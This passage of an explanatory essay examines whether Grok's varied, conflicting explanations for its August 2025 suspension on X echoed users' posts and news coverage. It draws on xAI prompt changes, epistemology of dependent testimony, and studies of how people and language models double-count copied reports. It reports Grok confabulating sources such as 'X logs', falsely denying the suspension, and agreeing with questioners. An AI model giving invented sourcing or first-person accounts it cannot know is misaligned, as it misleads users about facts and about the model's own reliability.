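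The statement is xAI's own account, and the company didn't publish the search logs. Still, xAI was admitting a fault rather than making an excuse, and the statement fits the traces that Willison and others had recorded. It is stronger evidence than anything available for August. The surname answer was trivial and obviously absurd, while "I was suspended for citing the ICJ" is the same sort of answer but sounds reasonable.

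### Two changes to the prompts

xAI's statement covered a second fault as well, the searches for Musk's opinions, and the company changed its prompts to deal with both. For the opinions, it added a line telling Grok that its answers must not come from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Willison links this to a change in xAI's public collection of prompts on GitHub but doesn't name the file.

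xAI responded to the surname problem by adding a no-search rule to a file called grok4_system_turn_prompt_v8.j2. The rule covered any question about Grok's "identity, behavior, or preferences". xAI later added "even when asked", so that a user could not override the rule by requesting a search. The wording already appears in *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025*, two days before the public statement. The Decoder reported that xAI had also left a comment in the prompt around then, promising that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

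Probably nobody outside xAI can be sure whether either line applied to @grok on 11 August. The no-search rule was in a file for Grok 4's chat assistant, and the bot on X had its own file, ask_grok_summarizer.j2. *grok* lists, under 20 July 2025, a copy of the bot's reply prompt that has neither line and matches the May text. But xAI had announced a new prompt for the bot that month, so this copy may have been out of date.

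Even an up-to-date public copy wouldn't settle the question. xAI began publishing prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated replies. Staff updated the public copies by hand. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison (2025) called this process inadequate because it had missed a line in use that July, and urged xAI to publish each new prompt automatically.

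### Would a ban on searching help?

If the no-search rule did apply to @grok and the model followed it, the model could still repeat posts from the thread, but no longer ones it had found by searching. If the thread had none to repeat, it would have to say it didn't know or confabulate, giving a plausible account with no source. It could also deny that the incident had happened, as The Intercept (2025) reported Grok was doing within days of the July posts.

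The ban would also keep out good information. xAI published a fairly detailed explanation of the July posts. A chat assistant following the ban would not have looked it up when a user asked about the posts, because the question was about Grok's behaviour. The community note and Full Fact's articles improved answers because the chatbots could read them. If X had posted the true cause of the August suspension an hour later, a ban would have blocked that post along with the guesses.

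A decent defence of the rule is that it is sound advice for any agent, including humans. People who accept what others say about them can end up in a spiral where they act a certain way, others describe them that way, and they come to believe it and act that way more. Some pride protects against this. A chatbot seems especially exposed because strangers can publish any number of claims about it, and it may read them all as facts. The surname case fits this argument very well.

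The usual reply is that an agent who followed the advice strictly could never learn anything about itself that it had not already noticed. Defenders can answer that an agent can distrust a claim and still keep it in mind as a hypothesis. That works for a person, who can check the claim against memory or watch how others react, but it works less well under a rule that forbids the search altogether. The advice also suits questions about Grok's name and values, which are for xAI to define, better than questions about another company's decision.

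An August 2024 prompt for Grok 2, included in *grok*, had a more fitting instruction. xAI told the model that it had no access to X's internal data and added, "Do not speculate on private information about accounts". A model that followed this could still search for a statement from X and report that there was none. The chat prompts of May and July 2025 don't contain the line. By February 2026, the no-search rule in the same collection covered only personal opinions on contentious political topics, and the warning about third-party sources on Grok's identity and behaviour was gone.

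## How to tell an echo from other wrong answers

xAI confirmed that Grok had found its "surname" through a search. Neither xAI nor X has said where the August replies came from, so outsiders have to work backwards from the wording. This is harder than it sounds, because a reply that repeats a rumour can look exactly like one that the model made up and that happens to agree with the rumour.

### Three conditions

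A self-explanation is an echo if it meets three conditions:

1. Its content matches public coverage of the incident, which includes users' posts.
2. The coverage appeared before the reply.
3. The reply would have been different if the coverage had been different.

Anyone who has the posts and their time stamps can check the first two conditions. These aren't enough, because a chatbot and users can make the same guess independently. The model learned from text by people much like the ones now posting, so it may blame "mass reports" without having read any of their posts. Only the third condition rules out this coincidence, but it isn't enough without the first. For example, a chatbot that denies its suspension because it finds no posts about it isn't repeating anyone, even though different coverage would have changed its answer.

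Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the third condition is really about probabilities. Let P₁ be the probability that the chatbot gives a certain reason when the matching post is in its context, and P₀ the probability when the post is missing. If the post never makes the reason less likely, the share of such replies that needed the post is

(P₁ − P₀) / P₁

An odd, specific reason is much better evidence of copying than a common one. Lark, the invented chatbot, blamed its suspension on its insult to the mayor with probability 0.6 and on mass reports with probability 0.3. Suppose deleting the post about the mayor cuts the first probability to 0.01. Deleting the post about mass reports cuts the second only to 0.2, because mass reporting by trolls is a stock explanation for any suspension. Then about 98% of the replies blaming the insult depended on the post about it, compared with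 only a third of the replies blaming mass reports.

For a real incident, outsiders can't measure P₀. They would have to run the afternoon of 11 August again without the posts.

### Changing the text and asking again

In a laboratory, researchers can test whether an answer came from retrieved text or from the model's weights. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, gave language models questions together with retrieved passages, and looked for a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the passages and the answer. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, usually 18 to 40 years off, and asked again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that kept the original had answered from its weights.

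Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify came from the weights. The four larger models still cited a passage for nearly all of these answers. A standard automatic check of whether the passages support the claim did no better than chance at identifying them. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) notes that a model can write an answer from its weights and then attach whichever passage fits. So even a source that the chatbot cites may have had no influence on the reply.

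The same numbers also partly support the echo theory. In every model, at least 84% of the classified answers followed the altered passages, so if a specific claim was in Grok's context and Grok repeated it, copying is a good first guess. The comparison is rough because these models were small, with at most about 15 billion parameters, and larger models tended to answer a greater share of questions from their weights. On the other hand, the true date was often in these models' weights, whereas Grok's weights held no facts about the suspension that could contradict a post.

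Abbas and colleagues at first edited the passages but mistakenly left the original value in the titles, which roughly doubled the apparent share of answers from memory. A fair rerun of the August replies would likewise require removing a theory from every post, quotation and headline in the context.

### Other origins for an answer

The most obvious alternative to an echo is confabulation. A confabulated account has no source, so deleting the coverage makes no difference to it. A reply can also mix the two. The New Arab quotes the deleted reply in which Grok blamed pro-Israel users and cited "X logs and patterns in similar flag waves". The accusation may have had a source, but as far as anyone knows Grok had no access to the logs, so the claim about them looks like confabulation.

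A chatbot may also simply agree with the questioner. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts it as sycophancy when a model affirms what a user states or implies at the expense of independent judgement. The test here is to change the question and leave the coverage alone. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured this by nudging models towards an answer s and then away from it:

S = log₁₀ [(P(s | nudge towards s) + τ) / (P(s | nudge away from s) + τ)]

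The tiny constant τ prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the nudge made no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model gave the answer ten times as often when nudged towards it. On 500 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52 (roughly three times as often) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 (about a third more often). The score depended heavily on the form of the nudge. When Llama 4 Scout had to choose the better of two texts, a confident command scored 1.83, while nudges phrased as questions scored no higher than 0.06.

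The six models did not include Grok and could not search, so the figures don't apply directly to it. They do suggest that asking "Was it mass reports?" may sway a chatbot less than telling it to treat mass reports as the cause. But the press didn't record the questions that prompted most of the August replies. When a question repeats a rumour, a chatbot that gives the same explanation could be agreeing with the user, echoing the coverage, or both. Only changing the question and the coverage separately would show which mattered more.

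The chatbot can also repeat the company's account of the incident from its system prompt. Willison (2026) quotes a notice in the prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about two related models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to which Anthropic suspended access on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls. In the notice, Anthropic gives the dates, states that Claude's information about the events comes only from this text, and instructs Claude not to deny the suspension. If Anthropic changed the notice, Claude's answer would probably change too, even if the news coverage stayed the same. But Anthropic also instructs Claude to check for newer information when it can search, so a single reply could combine the company's account with an echo.

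An accurate, attributed summary of the news is harder to distinguish from an echo, because it also changes with the coverage. It differs in what it asserts. "Some users blame its posts about Gaza" is a statement about users, and it is true or false whatever X's reasons were. Grok's reply to The Hill was close to such a summary. It said that the reason "remains unclear", that neither company had made an official statement, and that "Grok itself claimed in now-deleted posts" that comments about Gaza were responsible. But its last sentence stated, without attribution, that X's rules had caught these posts.

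An echo can be true. If Musk was right to call the suspension a dumb error, a chatbot that copied the phrase from him was also right. Similarly, proof that Grok invented the Gaza explanation would not show that X had some other reason for the suspension.

### The August replies

The table applies the first two conditions to the main accounts and gives the most likely interpretation of each. None of the accounts has passed a test of the third condition.

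| Account | Matching public text | Did the text come first? | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's "dumb error" | Musk's post | Almost certainly | Echo |
| Inappropriate or antisemitic posts | News of the July posts | Yes, by a month | Probably an echo of old news |
| Loosened filters | News of the July changes | Yes | Echo in part, with an added link to Gaza |
| Identifying a person in pornography | Reports of Grok's last reply before the suspension | Probably | Possible echo |
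| A statement about Gaza | Grok's own posts about Gaza | Yes, but not shown for the theory itself | Open |
| Automated flag, bugs or mass reports | Common explanations for suspensions | Not shown | Echo or guess |
| Homicide statistics | None that reporters found | Not applicable | Unplaced |
| No suspension | None for August, some details from July | July details only | Probably a mixture |

The "dumb error" reply is the strongest case of an echo. According to The New Arab, Grok said that Musk had made a "dumb error" before reinstating it. Musk had posted the phrase that Monday, and Grok's other explanations mention glitches, bugs and flags, so Grok probably didn't come up with the colloquial wording on its own. The New Arab quotes only those two words and doesn't say when Grok posted them, so in principle Musk could have borrowed them from Grok, but that seems far-fetched.

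Grok also seems to have garbled the source, unless the newspaper garbled it when paraphrasing. Musk called the suspension a dumb error but didn't say who had made it.

Grok could have written the reply without searching. Since Musk was answering Grok, a user who tagged the bot further down the same thread could have put Musk's words into its context. A rule against searching wouldn't have prevented that. The phrase is unlikely to have come from the system prompt, because many more of the replies should then have contained it.

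Several other replies seem to repeat news from July as if it were about August. In one that Gizmodo embedded, Grok blamed "inappropriate posts" and added that xAI had removed them and "implemented safeguards against hate speech". This closely matches July, when xAI deleted posts, and Rizwan quotes a statement from that month that xAI "has taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". No outlet reported new safeguards on 11 August. Al-Sibai found a reply that mentioned "earlier incidents in July". A month is a short time for news to reach a model's weights, so search results or posts in the thread are the more likely source.

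*Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* records a similar answer. Grok told the AFP reporter that a July update had made it less "politically correct", and that this led to blunt posts about Gaza and then to the suspension. The theme of political incorrectness was already public, because Willison had pointed out in July that Grok 4's prompt instructions included not shying away from politically incorrect claims. The link from the update to the Gaza posts and the suspension has no known source in July's coverage.

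Grok's adult-content explanation is specific, and Mediaite had already reported Grok's last reply, to a pornographic account, before adding that explanation to its story. Grok could have drawn on such reports or on its own post. If Harikrishnan is right that Grok had told the user it could not identify the woman, other people's versions of the exchange are the likelier source, because Grok's own post would have contradicted its explanation.

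The Gaza explanation, which got most of the headlines, is hard to classify. Mediaite added it in an update, after a user had asked Grok why X had suspended it, so in that story the theory came from Grok. Users may have proposed it earlier, but the press reports don't quote an earlier post that does. Grok's view of the war had been public for months, and the model may have found its own posts on Gaza and connected them to the suspension itself.

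The wording is another clue. Mediaite, The Daily Beast and AFP all quote replies with almost the same clause, "after I stated that Israel and the US are committing genocide in Gaza". Some of these replies may have copied an earlier one. But a model also tends to repeat itself when people ask it nearly the same question, and copying would not explain the first reply.

The French reply about homicide statistics is too specific to be a standard excuse, but nobody has found coverage that matches it. The user may have asked in a thread about crime and race, and the model fitted its answer to the subject, or the model may have found a post that reporters missed. Rizwan quotes the reply in translation but doesn't include the thread, so there is little evidence to favor either explanation.

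The denials probably have more than one origin. The plain denial that Gizmodo embedded continues, "Rumors like this often spread quickly—likely misinformation", which could be a reply to almost any rumour. In another, quoted by Al-Sibai, Grok called rumours of its "death" exaggerated, a variation on a famous Mark Twain line that was surely in its training data. But the denial in NDTV attributes the supposedly fake screenshot to "a July 2025 glitch" and an "update error", adding old news to a false claim about the new incident.

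### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that the August replies echoed coverage is good for the phrase "dumb error", fair for the details from July, and weak for the mentions of mass reports and technical faults. The searches behind the replies are unpublished, so the argument relies on timing, wording, and Grok's known tendency to search for information about itself. That tendency is weaker evidence if the July rule against such searches applied to the bot on X.

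Grok's reply in The Hill mentioned deleted posts and the lack of an official statement, details it is very unlikely to have learned in training. Unless it guessed, it must have got them from a search or from something in the conversation. At least one version of Grok was therefore probably reading about the suspension within a day or so.

Another possible explanation is that the model invented most of the accounts to fit each question. People who asked why got a reason, and the user who asked whether it was true got a denial. Hateful conduct, mass reports and bugs are all obvious guesses for a suspension on X. PC Gamer took roughly this view, and treated Musk's remark that Grok didn't know the reason as an admission of how such systems work. Invention explains the variety of the replies well, but it explains "dumb error" and the July safeguards much less well. For several replies, the best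 guess is that the model found some facts and invented the causal link between them.

### Self-diagnosis without any news

Models don't need coverage to produce a fluent account of their own failings. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which six models had to match three handwritten answers to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45, and state their confidence. The answers responded to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?", and the 17-year-old's was the most formal and hedged. The study ran 1,081 sessions through the companies' APIs, without the retrieval that a consumer chatbot might add.

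In 603 of the sessions, Lee then revealed the correct labels and asked the model what had led to its choices. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. A form of the word "stereotype" appeared in 68 of its 114 explanations, and 108 of them opened by thanking the user. Claude Fable 5 used the word in 18 of 96 explanations and Grok 4.5 in 5 of 113. Yet when the models saw the texts without any description of their origin, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy of the six (23%, compared with 33% for guessing) and the highest average confidence (88%). It attributed the 17-year-old's answer to one of the adults in 90% of trials.

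Lee concludes that such explanations are plausible writing and don't reveal how the model reached its choice. The evidence is narrower than that conclusion, because Lee counted words and did not check whether each explanation was true. "I stereotyped" may well be a fair description of what DeepSeek V4 did. The study also covers only three texts on one topic, and the sessions were separate, so the model had no chance to learn from its earlier explanations. But once the model had the right answers in its context, it could write a convincing diagnosis, just as any outsider who knows about stereotypes could. The AI tools that helped with the study also made up a summary of a code review and a quotation.

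Fluency and self-criticism in the August replies are therefore not signs of copying. A detailed confession from Grok could have come from news reports or from a general idea of what chatbots do wrong. This somewhat supports the sceptic's reading, especially for the vaguer accounts.

### Records that would decide

The most useful record would be the complete context of each reply, including the system prompt, the thread, the search queries and the results. In Willison's July tests, the app displayed part of this context, including Grok's queries and a list of the pages it had found. If a theory appears nowhere in the context, the reply was not an echo, unless the model had already been trained on the coverage. If the theory does appear, xAI could run the same version of the model a few hundred times with and without it, and compare how often the model gives that theory.

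Outsiders can do less, but they can still check the public posts. The surviving posts have time stamps, so searching X for the first mention of each theory would settle the order of events in some cases. The posts above each reply would show what the user had asked and what the thread was about. The French reply would be a good place to start, because a single argument about crime statistics earlier in the thread might explain it.

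## Why an echo adds no evidence

In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a man who doubts a story in the morning paper and buys several more copies to check it. All the copies carry the same story because they came off the same press. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* explains that the example belongs to an argument about memory. A person can't confirm a remembered timetable by picturing it, because checking requires something independent and nothing outside the memory can test the picture.

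The man does learn one small thing, that his first copy was not a misprint. Readers of the coverage of Grok's suspension were in a similar position. A second newspaper quoting the Gaza explanation made it more likely that Grok had really given that explanation, which was useful because Gizmodo could not verify its screenshots. But the second report was not evidence of why X suspended the account, unless someone in the chain of reporting had independent access to the facts.

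### What independence requires

A report is independent testimony if whoever made it learned the facts without relying on the other reports. Two neighbours who each saw the same car crash are independent witnesses. A third neighbour who heard about the crash from the first is not an independent witness, however honest they are.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) turns this idea into a procedure for grading AI search tools. For each source that a tool cites, the grader identifies the origin of its support for the claim, or "evidence root". Separate interviews or measurements have separate roots, even if they concern the same event. Reposts, reprints of one agency story and several channels of the same organisation share a root. A user's guess about Gaza, a Grok reply that copied it and an article quoting the reply would therefore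 share one root. Even that one is debatable, since the user gathered no evidence.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many people take each side. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same beliefs. But even if a thousand of them agree with him, an outsider has no more reason to believe him than if he spoke alone.

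The proof uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of some evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should leave a person's belief where it was. Let H be the hypothesis that posts about Gaza caused the suspension, U a user's post saying so, and G Grok's repetition of the post. For the two together,

P(U, G | H) / P(U, G | not H) = [P(U | H) / P(U | not H)] × [P(G | U, H) / P(G | U, not H)]

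The first factor is the post's value as evidence, and the second is what Grok's reply adds for someone who already knows about the post. If Grok is equally likely to repeat the post whether it is true or false, the second factor is 1 and the reply adds nothing. Goldman calls a follower that repeats claims this way a "non-discriminating reflector".

A chatbot that echoes news coverage adds no evidence, even if it echoes the coverage only some of the time. Suppose Grok repeats the Gaza theory in 60% of its replies, and would do so whatever the real cause. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, so a reply that repeats the theory doesn't support it. Grok's replies vary because of wording and chance, not the facts, so this variety doesn't make Grok an independent source. If Grok blames a glitch in one of the other 40% of replies, that isn't evidence against the Gaza theory either, since 0.4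 / 0.4 is also 1.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested a defence of treating agreement among more sources as stronger evidence. As Goldman reports it, people who know nothing about whether two sources depend on each other may assume they don't until they learn otherwise. This default is reasonable for two strangers but poor for a chatbot whose operator describes it as searching public posts before it answers.

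### Counting one guess three times

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that posts about Gaza caused the suspension. The reader sees a user's post making this claim, and judges that such a post is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The reader then sees Grok's reply and an article quoting it. The easiest way to update is to write the probability as odds (30% is 3 to 7) and multiply by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence.

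| What the reader counts | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| The post | 6 to 7 | 46% |
| The post and Grok's reply, as two witnesses | 12 to 7 | 63% |
| The post, the reply and the article, as three witnesses | 24 to 7 | 77% |

If Grok copied the post and the newspaper copied Grok, the reader should put the probability that the theory is right at 46%. A reader who treats the three as independent sources goes from thinking the theory is probably wrong to thinking it is probably right, based on one stranger's guess.

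Even 46% may be too high, because a ratio of 2 is right only if the user's guess tracks the truth fairly well. The user had seen only X's generic notice, and Grok's views on Gaza were well known, so many people would have blamed those views whatever the real cause was. With a ratio of 1.2, the post raises the reader's estimate from 30% to only 34%.

Some readers see only Grok's reply, and for them it does carry some information, because it suggests that a post exists. It carries less than the post itself would. Suppose that the post appears with probability 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.3 if it is false, so the ratio is again 2. Grok gives the Gaza explanation with probability 0.6 if the post is in its context and 0.1 if it isn't. Then

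P(G | H) = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40

P(G | not H) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

The reply alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, which raises the reader's estimate to about 41%. In this example, the reply is slightly weaker evidence than the post behind it, because Grok might have made up the explanation without reading any post. If the reader later finds the post, the estimate should rise to 46%, and the reply no longer affects it.

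None of this helps a reader who doesn't know whether Grok copied the post. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on what the reports say and how reliable each is can be right both when the second of two matching reports is a copy and when it is independent. The reader sees the same two reports in both cases, but the correct conclusions differ (46% if the second is a copy and 63% if it is independent, with the numbers above). The reader needs other information, such as time stamps or knowledge of how the second report came about.

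The theorem treats a report as a yes or no, but real text contains more information. A copied phrase like "dumb error" can reveal the source. An odd mistake shared by two reports is even stronger evidence of copying, since two people with separate access to the facts would seldom make the same one.

### Followers who filter

Few people are as passive as the guru's followers. The philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey have both objected that Goldman gives dependent sources too little credit. Coady argues that a person who relies on somebody has usually picked them over others, and if that person picks well, the choice is itself a sign that the source is good. Lackey argues that someone who compares a claim with what they already know, and would have rejected it if it didn't fit, has not merely copied it. Rumours can also deserve a little credit, because everyone who passes one on has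 at least not found it absurd.

Goldman can accept much of this. He describes two ways a second person's agreement can add evidence. The person may have reached the belief by a separate route, like a second eyewitness. Or they may have heard the first person's reasons, looked for objections the first person had missed, and found none that worked. Lackey's careful listener is close to this second case. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often and how well real followers filter what they hear.

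The same equation applies if the chatbot filters the theories it repeats. If Grok repeated true theories 60% of the time and false ones 30% of the time, its ratio would be 2, and it would count as a full second witness. If it repeated false ones 50% of the time instead, the ratio would be 1.2, and the reader's 46% would rise to 51%. The question is which ratio better describes a chatbot with a search tool.

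Language models do favour some sources over others, which is the kind of filter Coady has in mind. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting tables about invented people, buildings and companies, and varied the source named above each table. Most of the models preferred information from government offices and newspapers over information from individuals. That preference is sensible when there is an official statement to find, but an hour after a suspension there may be only users' posts and no institutional source to prefer. The models also favoured accounts with more followers, but a large following doesn't give anyone access to X's moderation records.

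Filtering out false claims requires knowledge to compare them with. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested four models that lacked such knowledge, giving them short news reports about invented people and asking whether each claim was true. The experiment's designers had decided which claims counted as true and which as false. The models accepted the false claims at nearly the same rates as the true ones, so Goldman's ratio was close to 1.

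The models were a little better at rejecting false reports that contradicted facts they had learned, but they also rejected true updates. After three copies of a report, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 31% of the false claims and 39% of the true updates. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more of the false claims (16%) than of the true updates (11%), but with 80 claims of each kind, that gap may be due to chance.

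A fresh suspension is like the invented people in this respect. A chatbot can probably rule out the silliest theories about it, but most readers can do that too. A reader who starts by giving the Gaza theory a 30% chance has already judged how plausible it is, and would count that judgement twice by giving Grok credit for offering a plausible theory.

Grok sometimes holds back, as it did with the rumour about Esmail Qaani. But its answers about the fake airport footage improved once it could read the community note. The note was the new evidence, and Grok's citing it shouldn't count as more. Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio for Grok's claims about itself, but a ratio much above 1 would be surprising in the first hours after an incident.

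### The first person and the "X logs"

Another of Goldman's examples fits chatbots fairly well. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of passing cars. You have some reason to believe the descriptions. Then you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded and isn't facing the road, so you no longer have that reason.

A reply that begins "I was suspended because" invites the initial trust people give a witness, because it sounds like a first-hand account. Users of X can come closest to checking the explanation themselves by reading the published prompts, but few have done so.

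The mistake can distort the reader's estimate more than counting a copy as one more stranger would. Suppose the reader thinks Grok is an insider who heard the reason for the decision from someone at X, and assumes such an insider would be ten times as likely to blame Gaza if Gaza was the cause than if it wasn't. With the user's post, the odds that Gaza was the cause become 60 to 7, or about 90%. Without the post, they are 30 to 7, or 81%. If Grok had put "users say" in front of the same theory, the reader's estimate would have been 46% or below.

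According to The New Arab, Grok's deleted reply about mass reporting named affiliates of AIPAC, an American pro-Israel lobby group, among those who had coordinated the complaints. The reply cited "X logs" and added, "Diverse sources confirm this suppression tactic." The first phrase suggests that Grok had direct access to the records, and the second suggests that several other people had checked. If both had been true, the reply would have been better evidence than anything else published about the suspension.

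Real logs could settle the matter, but in the passage that The New Arab printed, Grok gave no account names, times or numbers, and it didn't name any of the diverse sources. It claimed only that those sources confirm a tactic. Many independent people may well have seen that tactic used on other accounts. That makes the theory possible in this case, as in any other, but doesn't show that anybody used the tactic on Grok on 11 August.

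False sourcing of this kind can also influence other chatbots that read the reply. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even if nothing in the conversation authenticates the source. The phrase "Per X logs" may therefore influence the next model that finds the post, as it may influence a human reader.

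Human witnesses also absorb news coverage. In October 2002, while a sniper was shooting people around Washington, early reports mentioned a white van or truck. Police and television stations repeated the description, and people near later shootings reported white vans too. The police arrested two men who had been travelling in a blue Chevrolet Caprice. The witnesses had probably seen real white vans, which are so common that anyone looking for one will find it near almost any American car park. They would have seen one whether or not the sniper drove a white van, so the likelihood ratio of each new sighting was close to 1, even though the witnesses were present and honest.

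The comparison makes Grok seem a better source than it is in one respect. A witness near a shooting might also have noticed the Caprice, and a detective could have learned about it by interviewing that witness before the news broke. Grok has no earlier memory of the suspension for an interviewer to recover.

### Do people discount copies?

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, the psychologists Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether ordinary readers make the mistake in the worked example. They ran five online experiments with 240 Americans in each. In the first, people read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group also read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side.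 Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

The second group's confidence came very close to the first group's, but it should have matched the third group's if people counted only experts. The table shows how many points each kind of agreement raised confidence above that of the group that had read one article on each side.

| Experiment | Four separate sources | One source cited four times |
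|---|---|---|
| Articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax plan | +12 | +11 |
| Economy articles, with readers asked to identify the sources first | +14 | +11 |
| Economy articles, among readers who had said separate sources were more believable | +20 | +14 |
| Articles on a bear at a high school | +23 | +4 |

Inattention doesn't explain this, because readers were good at picking out the names they had seen. Most of them also didn't think that copies were just as good. Before the fourth experiment, half said that articles with separate sources would be more believable, a third saw no difference, and 16% preferred the shared source. Among those who preferred separate sources, the six-point gap was not statistically significant, but with only about 40 of them in each group, the experiment could have missed some real discounting.

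One defence of people who treated repeated reports from one source as extra evidence is that four journalists who all call the same expert may have picked that expert for a reason, which is roughly Coady's point. Yousif and colleagues used student essays in their second experiment to weaken this defence, since students had no special ability to judge economists, and the result barely changed. But the students could still have chosen the most convincing source they found, so the defence partly holds.

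The exception is the bear case, where readers discounted the repetition almost completely. Anyone at the school could have seen a bear if there was one, so readers seem to have asked who had actually seen it and found only one student. The cause of Grok's suspension is similar in some ways, because it happened on a particular day and certain people at X must have known about it. This should make readers more careful than they are with economic forecasts. But a first-person reply falsely presents Grok as an eyewitness, and no experiment in the series tested a source that does this.

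Later studies suggest that the illusion has limits. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, suspected that three or four articles were too few to show a difference. They showed people mock X posts in which news accounts reported experts' views on genetically modified crops. Readers saw one post on each side, then nine more in favour, in three batches. For one group, each of the nine posts cited a new expert, and for the other, all nine cited the same one.

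The first batch raised confidence about equally in both groups. After that, new experts kept raising it, but the repeated expert did not. This pattern appeared among the 132 people in the first experiment and was stronger in the second, where 146 people saw posts against the crops. So people do eventually notice repetition, but only after the first few copies have raised their confidence. Someone who sees a theory about Grok in a post, a reply and an article has seen it three times, which is about the number at which the two groups still looked alike.

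Connor Desai and colleagues also review earlier results suggesting large differences between individuals. In a 2025 study by Alister and others, only 23% of participants consistently preferred independent sources, and these people accounted for the small average effect. In a 2022 study, separate sources were more persuasive only if the experimenters strongly emphasised that they were separate. Some participants in this research said that an expert seemed more credible when cited often. A user who sees Grok quoted widely could reason the same way.

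Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the error of treating overlapping pieces of information as separate. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann found that many people made this error in laboratory experiments published in 2019. The subjects worked with numbers instead of news stories, which makes it less likely that the error comes only from trust in journalists or experts.

### Do language models discount copies?

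The same question applies to chatbots, because a search often returns several versions of one guess. None of the tests below used Grok, but they cover enough models to show how much the answer depends on the model and on how the copies look.

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 models that at first preferred a table from a government office to a conflicting one from a social-media user. All 13 switched when the user's table appeared twice under the same username. This repetition shifted the probability of their answers by about 30 percentage points on average. The shift was 34 points when the two copies had different usernames, but only 6 when both users were named above a single table. The models were therefore responding mostly to the repeated text rather than to the additional person. Telling them to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

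Metales and colleagues compared identical reports with reworded ones. The table shows how often each model accepted a false claim about an invented person. Without any report, the models accepted the claim at most 1% of the time.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three in different words | Three identical, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
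| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and the note did not change this. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise in acceptance from one report to three copies was not statistically significant, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. A chatbot that turns "Grok was suspended" into "I was suspended" produces this sort of new wording, and so does a reporter who paraphrases the reply.

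Different outlet names also affected the small models. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%. A user, a chatbot and a newspaper are very different sources, so a claim repeated by all three may seem independently confirmed even when it is an echo.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect score with the note overstates how well it did, because it also rejected the true claims. It believed a report with a note less than it had believed a single report without one, even though there was still one source. A reader who learns that Grok copied a post also still has one source, so they should go back to 46%, not below the 30% where they began.

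Other tests suggest that models handle exact copies better than paraphrases. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that most models discounted exact repetitions heavily. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) used 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions with 15,058 documents, and found that repeating one document in paraphrase changed models' answers more, on average, than distinct evidence did. This greater influence doesn't seem to make the answers more accurate. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which duplicates and paraphrases improved correctness only a little, while diverse documents improved it a lot.

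Newer models can do the arithmetic almost perfectly if they are told how the reports depend on one another. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, set up a puzzle with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each issued three reports. A single report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how closely reports from the same source were linked, so the experimenters could calculate the exact probability a perfect reasoner would give.

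Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three if their errors are independent, and as one if they are copies. At the test's two intermediate levels of dependence, they should count as about 1.7 and 1.3. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies as 2.9 reports, and the open-weight models Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B counted them as 3.4 and 5.5.

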